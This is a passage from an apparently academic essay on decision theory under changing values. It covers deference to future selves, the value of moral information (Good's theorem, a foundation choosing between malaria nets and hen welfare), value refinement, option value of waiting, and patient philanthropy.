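With different figures, the later self might be 20% confident if the claim is true and 80% confident if it is false. That could happen if the agent dealt badly with guilt and looked for more excuses the worse she found the hens' suffering to be. Her expected later credence would still equal her present credence of 50%, but her later self would make the grant only when it did harm, for an average loss of 3 units. So an agent's present credence can equal the average of her possible later credences even when she has good reason not to defer to them.

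An agent's trust in her later self affects what she should do today. Suppose she is certain that her later self will give hen suffering a weight of at least 0.3. Her later self will make every trade between hens and people that is good at that weight. If the agent would rather leave those trades to her later self than refuse them, she must already expect them to be good, so she should use a weight of at least 0.3 now. The argument about predictable change therefore still holds when it is based on trust instead of reflection.

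Trust can also be limited to certain questions. Dorst and colleagues observe that you may defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Parfit's Russian could likewise trust his older self about which fields flood without trusting him about who should own them.

Many decisions depend on questions of both kinds. Suppose the agent expects a year on farms to teach her about hens but also to make her impatient with people. Her weight for hens will rise from 0.1 to 0.3, which she thinks will be an improvement, and her weight for people will fall from 1 to 0.5, which she thinks won't. Her later self will then treat a hen's suffering as 60% as bad as a person's, and will use that ratio if the agent hands over the whole decision about her fund. She should instead combine the later weight for hens with her present weight for people,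 and treat a hen's suffering as 30% as bad. But to do this she has to predict how much of the change in the ratio will come from caring more about hens and how much from caring less about people. She couldn't learn this from her later self's choices, because they would depend only on the ratio.

### Selves that merely differ

Reflection and trust both assume that later values might be more accurate. Pettigrew doubts that all values are estimates of an objective standard. He became interested in changing values partly because he had long been undecided about adopting a child, after seeing friends come to value time with their children more than things they had valued before. It would be odd to say that parents had always been right about this and everyone else wrong.

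Pettigrew proposes evaluating options with a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between conservation work and the police. She likes directing her own work, which the police would hardly allow, but police training would probably lead her to value conformity more. Suppose, for illustration, that her present values score conservation at 8 and the police at 4, and that after joining the police she would score the police at 9. Conservation work would leave her values unchanged, so its score would stay at 8. If only her later values count, she should join the police, which scores 9. If her present and later values count equally, she should choose conservation, because the police averages only 6.5. This method requires comparing scores between selves, much as maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires comparing them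 between theories, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to the problem.

Choosing the weights is also difficult. Pettigrew discusses an argument from Parfit for giving less weight to more distant selves, with whom one has less in common, and asks whether past selves deserve any weight at all. These are sensible questions about a career, because each self has to live with the result. They are less relevant to the agent's fund, because hens and people will bear the consequences of her grants. A later self who has become indifferent to hens has no claim to a share in the decision just because she will be alive at the time.

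L. A. Paul raises a different worry in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach a person what something is like and also change what she cares about. Paul argues that the person can't know beforehand what the experience will be like for her, so she can't assign it a value as standard decision theory requires. If this is right, she also can't work out the average that the reflection principle calls for. Paul suggests that such a person might choose based on whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences will be like.

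An agent deciding whether to create a new kind of being can't ask anyone what it is like to live among them, whereas an expectant parent can ask other parents, though they may differ from her. Wanting to discover who one will become also seems a poor reason to create beings who could suffer as a result, even if it might be a good enough reason to change careers.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson consider what to do when one expects to become aware of possibilities that one can't yet describe. In 2021 they proposed two principles, according to London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025): a person's present credences should equal the credences she expects to have after her awareness grows, and she should not expect the growth to change how she ranks her options. London and Mohseni adopt a similar rule for the case where people draw finer distinctions among their options.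 Under the two principles, a person can be sure that she has overlooked important considerations about the new beings and still have no reason to change her mind about them. She would have a reason only if she expected those considerations to favour one side.

This seems right, but she has very little basis for such expectations, and the result can depend on whose weight she holds fixed. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance she will come to regard a new being's suffering as exactly as bad as a human's, and a 1% chance she will come to regard it as a thousand times as bad. If she fixes the human weight at 1, the new being's average weight is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11. If she fixes the new being's weight at 1, the average human weight is about 0.99, so the two count almost equally. Harry had the same difficulty with his chicken, and knowing that her values will improve doesn't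 help her resolve it.

### Giving future values no weight

Some anti-realists give no weight to their future values. Such a person might say that moral disagreement is like disagreement about whether apples taste good, so neither side is mistaken. He expects his values to move towards the average person's as he gets older, but sees no reason to serve the average person's values now.

The anti-realist must at least treat his future tastes as facts to consider when he plans. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month in return for a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't then, and buying it because he likes rides now would be foolish. The anti-realist can accept this and still deny that his future moral values have any authority over what he does for others today.

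Many expected changes in values give a moral antirealist no reason to defer now. If he will come to care less about hens only because his neighbours do, he has no reason to care less now. A realist would say the same, unless she took the neighbours' opinion as evidence about what is right. In Parfit's example, a young Russian fears that he will lose his ideals as he ages. He can refuse to defer to his later values without believing in moral facts.

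The best reply is that the anti-realist's present values already give him a reason to defer to some changes in those values. If he cares about hens because they can suffer, how much he cares should depend on how much they suffer, and he may be wrong about that. Suppose he is sure that accurate information alone would raise the weight he gives hens from 0.1 to 0.3. If he keeps using 0.1, he bases his treatment of them on what he himself regards as ignorance. He could consistently insist that he cares about hens only as he now imagines them, whatever they are really like, but that would be a strange thing to care about, like wanting a robot puppy to be happy after learning that it feels nothing.

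This reply doesn't cover changes in his basic values that no new information explains. If he doesn't now approve of how such a change would come about, he can reject it without inconsistency. He might also give some credence to moral realism. If he has 10% credence that there is a moral truth and that his later values will be closer to it, he may have some reason to move towards them. How far he should move depends on how the stakes if realism is true compare with the stakes if it is false.

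To refuse to look ahead, he also needs present values to act on. He probably has them about promises and may have them about hens. But someone with no settled values about a new kind of being can't avoid the question by resolving to act on her present values.

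## What better values are worth before acting

If the agent already knows how study would change her view of hens, she can change it today. Usually she doesn't know, and she can find out only by spending time and money that could have gone to hens or to patients. Before she starts studying, she needs some idea of what a better answer would be worth to her.

### Good's theorem

Decision theorists have a standard way to calculate what information about facts is worth. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with an ice-cream seller who has fifty cones and earns $1 on each one he sells. He can reserve a stall by the beach for $10. On a sunny day he would sell every cone and clear $40, and on a rainy day he would sell none and lose $10. He thinks sun and rain are equally likely, so the stall is worth $15 to him on average and he should reserve it. A perfectly reliable forecaster offers to tell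 him tomorrow's weather. If she predicts sun, he will reserve the stall, as he would have done anyway. If she predicts rain, he will stay at home and save $10. He expects to save that $10 half the time, so her forecast is worth $5. If she were right only 90% of the time, it would be worth $2.50.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximizes expected utility should expect to do at least as well by looking at free evidence before choosing as by choosing at once, and better if the evidence might change her choice. Good was answering A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer to bet on a horse using more evidence if a probability based on less is also correct relative to the evidence it uses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes earlier versions of Good's argument, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the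 Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The proof compares two orders of doing things. Someone who chooses now has to pick one act for every possible result of the observation. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result. Let f(j, k) be the expected utility of act j if the result is k, multiplied by the chance of k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of looking first. It can't be smaller than the right side, because a person who looks can still do what she would have done without looking. For the ice-cream seller, the left side is 20 + 0 = 20 and the right side is 20 − 5 = 15.

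In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms makes explicit several assumptions that the proof depends on. Looking must not spoil the thing one looks at, as it does when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The person must also be certain that she will respond correctly to the evidence and then choose the best act. For example, if a captor is about to make a prisoner believe the opposite of whatever she observes, she has no reason to observe anything. London and Mohseni add that information can hurt people when others respond to their having it.

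Good's theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act partly by what it is a sign of. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with $1,000 that you can see in another box. A good predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. If you accept evidential decision theory, you take only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that the million is there. But if you looked inside first, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and that is a sign that the closed box is empty, so you would turn down a free look.

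### Learning by thinking

Much moral inquiry consists of thinking, with no observation at all. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds in such cases if the person regards the coming change of mind as learning. His test, condition M, is roughly

P(claim is true, given that my later credence in it will be x) = x

If the agent supposes that she will end up 90% confident that hens matter a great deal, then on that supposition she should think it 90% likely now. Ulysses fails this test because, when he imagines the sirens convincing him that the rocks are safe, he still thinks they are dangerous.

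Condition M is more demanding than the reflection principle. Suppose an agent makes more excuses the worse she finds the hens' suffering to be. She can satisfy the reflection principle but fails condition M, because if she learned that she would come to doubt that hens matter, she could infer that they do.

### The price of a moral answer

MacAskill and colleagues apply the same method to moral information, by which they mean anything that should change a person's credence in a basic moral claim, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition. Its value is the expected choiceworthiness of the choice she would make with it, minus the expected choiceworthiness of the choice she would make without it. In symbols,

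value = Σⱼ C(Iⱼ) × max over A of [Σᵢ C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) × CWᵢ(A)] − max over A of [Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)]

Here I₁, I₂ and so on are the possible results of the inquiry, and C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) is her credence in theory i after result j. "Max over A" means she takes the option with the highest score.

Their main example is the leader of a foundation with $10 million to give away. She can buy malaria nets, which provide one year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. Or she can support campaigns to get hens out of cages. Every $100 lets 3,800 hens live for about a year outside a cage, so $10 million would help 380 million hens. She is 99% sure that this has no value, and has 1% credence that improving one hen's year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year, in which case the campaigns are worth 3.8 million healthy years. Their expected value is 1% of that, or 38,000, so she should buy the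 nets.

Suppose she could learn for certain whether the hens matter at this rate. There is a 1% chance that the answer would be yes, in which case she would switch and gain 3.7 million healthy years. Otherwise, she would buy the nets as planned and gain nothing. Learning the answer is therefore worth an expected 37,000 healthy years. Since she can buy a healthy year for $100, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million on top of her budget. If she had to pay out of the $10 million itself, her limit would be $2.7 million.

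She can't buy certainty, so MacAskill and colleagues also consider what she would gain from studying the philosophical literature on animals. Suppose that the majority of philosophers are right about moral questions 90% of the time. She thinks it 1% likely that hens matter, so the chance that the majority favour the hens is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.8%. Most of that is the chance that the majority favour the hens mistakenly, so even after learning their view, she should be only 0.009/0.108 = 8.3% confident that they are right. That is still enough to make her switch, because 8.3% of 3.8 million is about 317,000, more than 100,000.

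The same calculation gives these results for other levels of reliability:

| How often the majority are right | Chance they favour hens | Her credence if they do | Value in healthy years | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | 37,000 | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 23,400 | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 3,000 | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0 | 0 |

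To find the level at which the literature becomes worth reading, let r be how often the majority are right, and suppose she switches to the hens whenever they favour them. The gain is

0.01r × 3,800,000 − [0.01r + 0.99(1 − r)] × 100,000 = 136,000r − 99,000

The first term is what she can expect to achieve for hens, and the second is what she gives up by not buying nets. The gain is zero when r = 99/136, or about 73%. For lower values of r the formula gives a loss, but she can avoid this by buying the nets whatever the majority think, so the literature is worth nothing to her.

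### Answers that cannot change the choice

Information that is 70% reliable is worth nothing for this decision. Hearing that the majority favour hens would raise the leader's credence from 1% to 2.3%, but she needs a credence above 100,000/3,800,000, or about 2.6%, before the campaigns are the better choice. If every possible result leaves her below that point, she will buy the nets whatever she hears. She might still enjoy knowing more, or use what she learned in another decision.

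Suppose the agent with the charitable fund has $10,000, faces the same two options, and gives 60% credence to the view that hens matter at this rate. The nets would provide 100 healthy years, and the campaigns have an expected value of 60% of 3,800, or 2,280, so she should already support the campaigns. A certain answer would still be worth 40 healthy years to her, because there is a 40% chance that she would learn hens don't matter at this rate and switch to the nets. But to change her choice, a verdict against hens would have to lower her credence from 60% to below 2.6%, which would take a source that is right more than 98% of the time. Philosophers who were right 90% of the time would therefore be worth nothing to her, although they would be worth $2.3 million to the leader.

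A single figure for reliability also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. Suppose the majority would overlook the hens 30% of the time if hens matter, and would wrongly favour them only 10% of the time if they don't. Their opinion is then worth 16,000 healthy years to the foundation's leader. If the two error rates are swapped, it is worth only 3,600. False alarms reduce the value more because she starts out 99% sure that hens don't matter, so there are many more chances for one. MacAskill and colleagues leave open which mistake is more likely when people use philosophical argument to judge whether an act is wrong.

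They note that foundations almost never spend money on moral inquiry, though choosing between causes requires moral judgements. The example supports spending more on it, as long as the inquiry is reliable enough. The value of information is the most one should pay for it, but even if the philosophical literature were worth only $300,000 to the leader, she could hire someone to read it for much less.

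### Which scale to use

MacAskill and colleagues also consider a student who can spend her forty-year career working for a charity or as a lawyer. At the charity she would save the lives of a hundred strangers. As a lawyer she could help 22 relatives, each by 30% as much as saving a life would. She has 95% credence in a partial view, on which benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% credence in an impartial view, on which they matter equally. If saving a stranger is worth 1 on the partial view, and helping her family is worth the same on both views, law scores 0.3 × 22 × 100 = 660 and the charity scores 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 595.

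She should choose law, but there is a 5% chance that learning the answer for certain would lead her to choose the charity instead, a gain of 10,000 − 660 = 9,340 units. Learning the answer is therefore worth 5% of 9,340, or 467 units. If studying ethics would provide the answer, she should be willing to spend up to 41% of her forty years, or more than sixteen years, studying it. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this exaggerates what she should give up in practice, because people often achieve most late in their careers and too many years of study could close off jobs.

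The result depends even more on the scale. Suppose saving a stranger is worth 1 on both views, and helping her family is worth less on the impartial view. Law then scores about 627 and the charity 100, and a certain answer is worth 0.05 × (100 − 6.6), or 4.67 units. She should now give up less than four months for that answer. As with Harry's chicken, only the scale has changed. So someone who doesn't know how to compare the stakes on two moral views doesn't know what it is worth to find out which is true. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, argues that such comparisons are only sometimes possible, and leaves information about value out of his own model partly because the worth of that information may not always be well defined.

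### Refusing a free answer

Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness may refuse a free answer to a moral question, though Good's theorem might suggest otherwise. *The Value of Normative Information* (Russell 2021) gives an example. Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or exchange it for a gamble on a coin toss that yields 96 or nothing. She thinks it equally likely that she should maximize expected value, on which the gamble is worth 48, or follow a theory that penalizes risk, on which it is worth 24. An oracle will tell her for free which theory is correct. If she asks, she will gamble if the answer is to maximize expected value and keep the sticker if it is the theory that penalizes risk.

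On the expected-value theory, asking is worth 40, because the oracle might talk her out of a good gamble. On the cautious theory, it is worth 22, because asking is itself risky. The average is 31, compared with 36 for gambling straight away, so Rita should refuse to ask if she maximizes expected choiceworthiness.

The same thing can happen to the foundation's leader. A plan to ask and then act is worth 99,000 healthy years on the view that hens don't count, because it has a 1% chance of wasting the whole budget on hens. It is worth 137,000 on the view that they do count. Weighted by her credences, the plan is worth 99,380, less than the 100,000 she gets from buying nets at once. But this calculation includes a case that can't happen, in which hens don't count and a perfect source tells her that they do.

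Russell suggests assessing each theory only in the cases where it is true. Asking is then worth 40 to Rita and 137,000 healthy years to the leader, 37,000 more than the nets. The formula in *Moral Uncertainty* works the same way, because it weights each theory by the credence the leader would have in it after each result. But Russell finds that a person who always prefers to know the answers to normative questions can't, in general, also always prefer to know the answers to factual ones. The leader avoids this conflict because both of her views treat risk the same way, so she can treat the moral status of hens as the ice-cream seller treats the weather.

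### Splitting an option

So far, the agent has known the possible answers in advance and only had to learn which was right. But often a person has barely worked out what her options are or what she wants from them. London and Mohseni wanted a result like Good's for this situation. They model what they call value refinement, in which a person divides an act into more specific versions and evaluates each one.

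In their illustration, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and think they must either share it or fight over it. After some thought, they see there is more than one way to share it. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they care about.

In the formal model, the agent splits act A into two versions, which she will come to value at u₁ and u₂. She doesn't know these values yet, but she has beliefs about what they might be. London and Mohseni require her beliefs to satisfy the refinement reflection principle,

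present value of A = expected value of [q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

where q is the probability that doing A would mean doing the first version. In other words, she shouldn't expect closer thought to make A look better or worse on average. They also require some chance that the two versions will differ in value. Given both conditions, they prove that if A is currently her best option, refining it at no cost has positive expected value. The reason is simple. The better of two unequal things is worth more than any average of them, and she can choose the better one after refining, whereas before she had to accept the average.

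Suppose the agent values a grant for better hen housing at 10. She thinks closer study is equally likely to split the grant into versions worth 14 and 6 or into two versions worth 10 each. If she would otherwise be equally likely to fund either version, the average is 10 in both cases, so the reflection principle holds. After refining, she would choose a version worth 14 half the time and one worth 10 the other half. Her expected result is 12, so refining is worthwhile if she gives up less than 2 in value to do it.

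London and Mohseni also consider a person with two conflicting values. Splitting an act may reveal a version that is better than every alternative on both values, in which case she needn't decide how much weight each deserves. They prove that this has some chance of happening whenever her beliefs don't rule it out, though the chance may be very small. For the agent's fund, such a version would have to be a hen project that also saved more human lives than the health programme.

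The model also extends to two people. In simple games where one player's gain is the other's loss, refining their values can reveal outcomes that both prefer, unless the rules guarantee that their interests stay opposed, as in chess. In bargaining, both sides can expect to gain if they might care about different parts of what they are dividing. The expected gain is greatest when their priorities are exactly opposite, as when one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind.

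### When to stop

Each refinement takes effort, which London and Mohseni assume is the same fixed loss each time. They also assume that each refinement brings a smaller expected gain than the last, with the gains shrinking towards zero. The best policy is then to keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. If the gains are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and the loss is 0.6 per refinement, the agent should refine twice and stop, for a net gain of 1.8. If even the first gain is smaller than the loss, she shouldn't start.

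Moral inquiry may not fit the assumption of shrinking gains. Someone can read about animal minds for months before anything she learns affects her choice. If the first step has a benefit of 0.5, the second has a benefit of 3, and each has a downside of 1, she would not start under the rule, although taking both steps would leave her 1.5 better off. She would do better to estimate the value of a whole course of study before beginning it.

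Skyrms imagines a person who can always get more free information and always postpone her decision. Good's theorem seems to favour looking once more at every stage, but if she always does so, she will never act. The theorem doesn't cover this policy, because it compares choosing now with choosing after another look, and she never chooses. Skyrms concludes that she has to evaluate a whole strategy for deliberating, and suggests a time limit as one way to ensure that a strategy ends in a decision. Harris similarly argues that a person always faces a forced choice between deciding now and deliberating further.

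### What refinement does not cover

London and Mohseni conclude that a rational agent should refine her values before she maximizes. But the gain in their theorem comes from having finer options. The agent who found a housing grant worth 14 may want exactly what she wanted before and have only noticed a better way to get it. London and Mohseni say they are modelling a more precise statement of commitments a person already endorses, and they set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences. If someone spends a year on farms and comes to care about hens in a new way, their theorem doesn't apply.

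The gain also depends on what she would have done without refining. Suppose she would have noticed the better housing design anyway when signing the contract, so that q is 0.9 for the version worth 14. Then the grant was already worth 11.6 to her, and refining it adds only 0.4. If she has no control over which version comes about, refining adds nothing.

She can also benefit from a change in how she values a whole option. Suppose study will lead her to value the housing grant at either 16 or 4, with equal chances, and every version of the grant will be worth the same, so she gains nothing by choosing among versions. If the health programme is worth 9, she can switch to it when the grant turns out to be worth 4. Her expected result is then 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 9 = 12.5, which is 2.5 more than the 10 she would expect from always choosing the grant. The foundation's leader hopes for this kind of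 gain, and it is closer to what people usually mean by acquiring better values. The gain is real only if the new valuations are more accurate than the old one.

The refinement reflection principle can't guarantee that. Suppose that half the time the housing grant really does divide into versions worth 14 and 6, but an egg producer pays for the agent's study and she comes away with the two values reversed. Her later valuations still average 10, so she satisfies the principle, and she expects to choose something she will then value at 12 on average. But whenever the versions differ, she will pick the one that is really worth 6. By accurate values she can therefore expect only (6 + 10)/2 = 8, and she would have done better not to study the question. To rule this out, she needs something like condition M for values. Supposing that she will come to value a version at 14, she should now regard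 it as worth 14.

### Learning or overconfidence

The value of moral inquiry before acting depends on how reliable that inquiry is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that a person can make a rough estimate by counting how often she has changed her mind after some months of study and asking how much difference each change made to the value of her decisions. If she has never studied ethics, she can use the experience of people who have.

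Christian Tarsney objected that a person who often changes her mind may be overconfident, jumping from one strong opinion to the next without learning anything. They agree that people are often too confident about ethics and probably react too strongly to new arguments, but reply that overconfidence, self-interest, conformity and a preference for the status quo also make people keep views they should have given up. Someone who studies moral philosophy meets more arguments than she otherwise would, and so has more evidence. Philosophers are also more likely than the general public to hold certain views, for example that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat.

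This reply shows that a record of changed opinions could understate how much there is to learn as well as overstate it, but not that the two errors cancel out. More arguments help only those who respond well to them, and philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments were as easily swayed by the order of cases as anyone else. The views common among philosophers may result from their studies, but they may also reflect who chooses to study philosophy.

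A record of changed opinions can mislead. In the worst case, the foundation's leader would come to favour hens or people at random. She would change her mind half the time, which might look like a great deal of learning. If she acted on each new opinion, her expected result would be 69,000 healthy years, halfway between 100,000 and 38,000, and 31,000 fewer than if she had not inquired. A smaller mistake about how far to trust new information can also hurt her, even if the information is free. If she thinks philosophers are right 90% of the time and they are actually right 70% of the time, she will follow their advice when she should ignore it. She then loses 3,800 healthy years on average, and she may also have paid up to $2.3 million for the advice.

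### Inquiry into alien cases

In the foundation example, raising the advice's reliability from 70% to 75% raises its value from nothing to $300,000. Telling these levels apart by testing would require several hundred moral questions with known answers. Nobody has such a list even for hens, and for new kinds of beings it is hard to think of even one question whose answer is known but not obvious.

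How reliable inquiry must be to be worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If a year outside a cage were worth a fiftieth of a healthy human year instead of a hundredth, the leader's break-even point would fall from 73% to 57%. Doubling this one uncertain figure would make advice between those two levels of reliability useful instead of useless. For beings of a new kind, the agent's estimate of the stakes could be wrong by far more than a factor of two. She could easily persuade herself that almost any research about them was worth paying for, or that none was.

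She may not even have precise credences to put into the formula. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given plausible accounts of how they should decide. As an artificial example of how evidence can hurt them, suppose the agent's credence that the new beings can suffer is anywhere from 10% to 90%, and she judges any bet by its worst expected value over that range. She can bet on a fair coin, winning 3 on heads and losing 2 on tails, so she values the bet at 0.5 and would accept it. But first, someone who knows the answer offers to tell her whether the coin "matches" it, where heads matches if the beings can suffer and tails matches if they can't. Either reply will spread her credence in heads from 50% to the whole range from 10% to 90%. The worst expected value of the bet is then 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5, so she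 will turn it down. Since she can foresee this, she would do better to decline the information.

Some inquiry about new beings should still be fairly reliable. Scientists who study which physical systems have experiences can test their methods on familiar animals. Refinement can help too, since the agent may be able to rank two versions of a project without knowing how good either is. She might prefer creating beings whose distress people could recognize to creating otherwise similar beings whose distress they couldn't. She would then know which version to choose if she goes ahead, but not whether to go ahead. And if she would refuse to create a trillion such beings whatever a study of their moral status might find, she doesn't need the study to decide.

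## Waiting, and choices that cannot be undone

The agent can decide not to create a new kind of being this year and still create it next year, but she can't undo creating it, because the beings will then exist and have lives of their own. That is a reason to wait, even if creating them now looks slightly better than never creating them. Economists can calculate how strong such a reason is, using a method they first developed for decisions about wild land.

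### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that its owner could develop now or later. Nobody yet knows how much the land is worth in its natural state. If the owner waits and learns that it is worth little, she can still build on it, but if she builds and then learns that it was precious, she can't restore it. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value, even if she doesn't mind taking risks, and she misses that value if she only compares average costs and benefits. Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" in another 1974 paper.

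The OECD defines this quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The landowner might learn facts, such as how rare the land's wildlife is, while the agent hopes to learn how much something matters. For her, the value of waiting therefore depends on how good her later moral judgement will be.

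Suppose that an irreversible project is worth +10 on one moral view and −12 on another, and she has 60% credence in the first. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, and never acting is worth 0, so if she had to decide today for good, she should go ahead. Now suppose she can wait, and her later judgement has probability r of being right, whichever view is true. She will then go ahead rightly with probability 0.6r and wrongly with probability 0.4(1 − r), so waiting is worth

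0.6r × 10 − 0.4(1 − r) × 12 = 10.8r − 4.8

before any cost of delay. This is more than 1.2 only if r is above about 0.56. Below that level her later judgement would be too unreliable to change her choice, and she would do better to ignore it. If r is 0.7, waiting is worth 2.76, more than twice as much as acting now.

Delay usually destroys some value too. At r = 0.7, the agent could lose up to 57% of the value of waiting and still do as well as by acting now, since 1.2 is about 43% of 2.76. She would have about sixteen years to reach her better judgement if each year of delay destroyed 5% of the remaining value, and less than four if each year destroyed 20%.

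*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two quantities that economists call "option value". Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who preserves the land. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the net value of preserving the land when one will learn. Suppose a project is worth 1.2 if the agent acts now, and delay reduces its value by a fifth. Waiting is then worth 2.21 with learning and 0.96 without, so learning adds 1.25, but the net gain from waiting rather than acting now is only 1.01. If delay reduced the project's value by four fifths, learning would still add 0.31, but waiting would be worth only 0.55, so the agent should act at once. She therefore can't justify waiting just by showing that she would learn something.

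The agent may also be able to act on a smaller scale. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the theory's conclusions need changing when people can develop land by degrees. She could create ten new beings instead of a trillion, and might learn more from living with them than from any amount of waiting. Creating the ten would still be irreversible, but a mistake would do far less harm.

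### What the example leaves out

The example assumes she can always reverse a decision not to act, but inaction can be just as final, as it is for the friend who moves on Saturday and the hens in cages this year. Spending can be irreversible too. The OECD mentions equipment that has only one use, such as fishing fleets, and a farmer who replaces cages with barns may never recover the cost. Each option in the hen decision therefore rules out some later choices, and the agent has to ask which loss would be worse and which she could more easily repair.

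Others may also suffer while she thinks. At r = 0.7, waiting is worth 1.56 more than acting now. If each year of delay allowed harm worth 0.3 on the same scale, five years of study would cancel nearly all of that advantage. With hens, she is also unsure how large the harm is, since a year in cages does almost no harm on one view and great harm on another. She has to average over those views to estimate the harm of waiting, just as she does to estimate the benefit of acting.

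The decision may pass to someone else before she makes it. Suppose her successor would judge no better than a coin toss, so that leaving the choice to him is worth 10.8 × 0.5 − 4.8 = 0.6. If there is a 40% chance that the decision passes to him, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2.76 + 0.4 × 0.6, or about 1.90, and is still the better choice. It stops being the better choice when that chance rises above about 72%.

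Finally, she may learn the answer and not act on it, like the students who condemned factory-farmed meat but kept buying it. If there is only a 40% chance that she would act on a favourable answer, waiting is worth about 1.10 and she should act now.

### Giving now or later

Donors face this choice when they decide whether to give money away now or invest it and give more later. Benjamin Franklin left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each on condition that they wait 200 years to spend it. By 1990, Boston had $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million.

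*Investing to give*, a study by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, estimates what a donor with $1 million would achieve by waiting ten years to give. It multiplies together the growth of the investment, the chance that the money and the donor's intentions survive, and the change in how much good each dollar does.

| Donor's aim | Average good done by waiting, compared with giving now | Chance that waiting does more good |
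|---|---|---|
| Improve the long-term future | 9 times | 70% |
| Reduce animal suffering soon | 4.2 times | 60% |
| Help people alive today | 2.1 times | 50% |

For the long-term future, the 90% interval runs from 0.1 times to almost 40 times. The high average comes mainly from the possibility of learning something very valuable. Many, though not all, of the experts surveyed thought there was a real chance that better knowledge would make giving more than ten times as effective, but Founders Pledge warns that its survey had important limitations. The last row of the table shows how much a few very good outcomes can raise the average. A donor helping people alive today does about twice as much good on average by waiting, but she has an even chance of doing no better than if she had given at once.

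Much of this learning is about which projects work rather than what matters. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, estimates how much its best charities spend to do as much good as saving a life. According to *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, the lowest estimate fell from $3,463 in 2013 to $443 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The later improvements came mainly from treating children for worms more cheaply. That progress is valuable, but it gives the agent no reason to expect equally fast progress in working out how much hens matter.

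The same essay estimates that individual donors lose their commitment at a rate of roughly 10% a year, based on a few small surveys of people who had set out to give effectively. For institutions it uses 0.5% a year, which comes from the economist Philip Trammell's quick look at foundations over the past thousand years. At these rates, an individual has a 35% chance of still being committed after ten years, and an institution has a 95% chance. If the money doubles over that time, which Founders Pledge considers typical before inflation, the individual can expect to give only 70% of what she could give now, while the institution can expect to give 190%. To make up for the risk of losing her commitment, the individual would have to learn enough to do at least 1.43 times as much good with each dollar. This calculation counts everyone who stops giving as a loss, although some may have changed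 their minds for good reasons.

A donor can reduce the risk from drift in her values by putting the money in a fund that must by law spend it on charity. She then can't spend it on herself, but she can still change her mind about which charities are best. A fund that could support only hens would protect her against more kinds of drift, but it would also stop her from acting on much of what she learned.

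Founders Pledge argues that investing keeps more options open, because a donor who gives now loses every other option, while one who invests loses only the option of giving now. That is true of the donor's money, but the people and animals she could have helped this year may not be there to help later. *Pay It Forward* (Galle 2016) objects that American foundations and similar bodies hold about $1 trillion and spend a tiny fraction of it each year while urgent needs go unmet. American law encourages this slow spending by letting donors take the full tax deduction when they give, no matter when the foundation spends the money.

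Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who invest it at 7% a year. In a hundred years it would grow to about $8.7 trillion, just as it would if a foundation invested it, but the recipients could spend some of it sooner if they needed to. This is a good argument when the recipients know what they need better than the donor does. It doesn't apply when the recipients are hens, which can't invest, or when the donor doesn't yet know whom she ought to help.

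Whether to wait also depends on what other donors do. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that when some funders are more patient than others, the patient ones often do best to invest everything for a long time. If other people are already paying for better henhouses, the agent gives up less by holding her money back. She can also spend some of it on learning. Founders Pledge distinguishes learning that will happen whatever a donor does from learning she pays for. She can wait for the first kind, but the second is a reason to spend now, for example on a study of what hens feel.

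### A long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that humanity wait before making its largest irreversible choices. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) proposes three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a low level, then spends a long time working out what is worth wanting, and only afterwards sets out to achieve it. Ord calls the middle stage the Long Reflection. He asks people to be confident enough about their broad aims before each step that may be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology, but not to settle every question first.

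MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. If humanity or its successors last for a billion years, the debate would take up 1/100,000 of that time. With the figures from the two-period example, such a small delay would be justified for almost any r above 0.56. But this conclusion assumes that the pause is possible and that people would think well during it.

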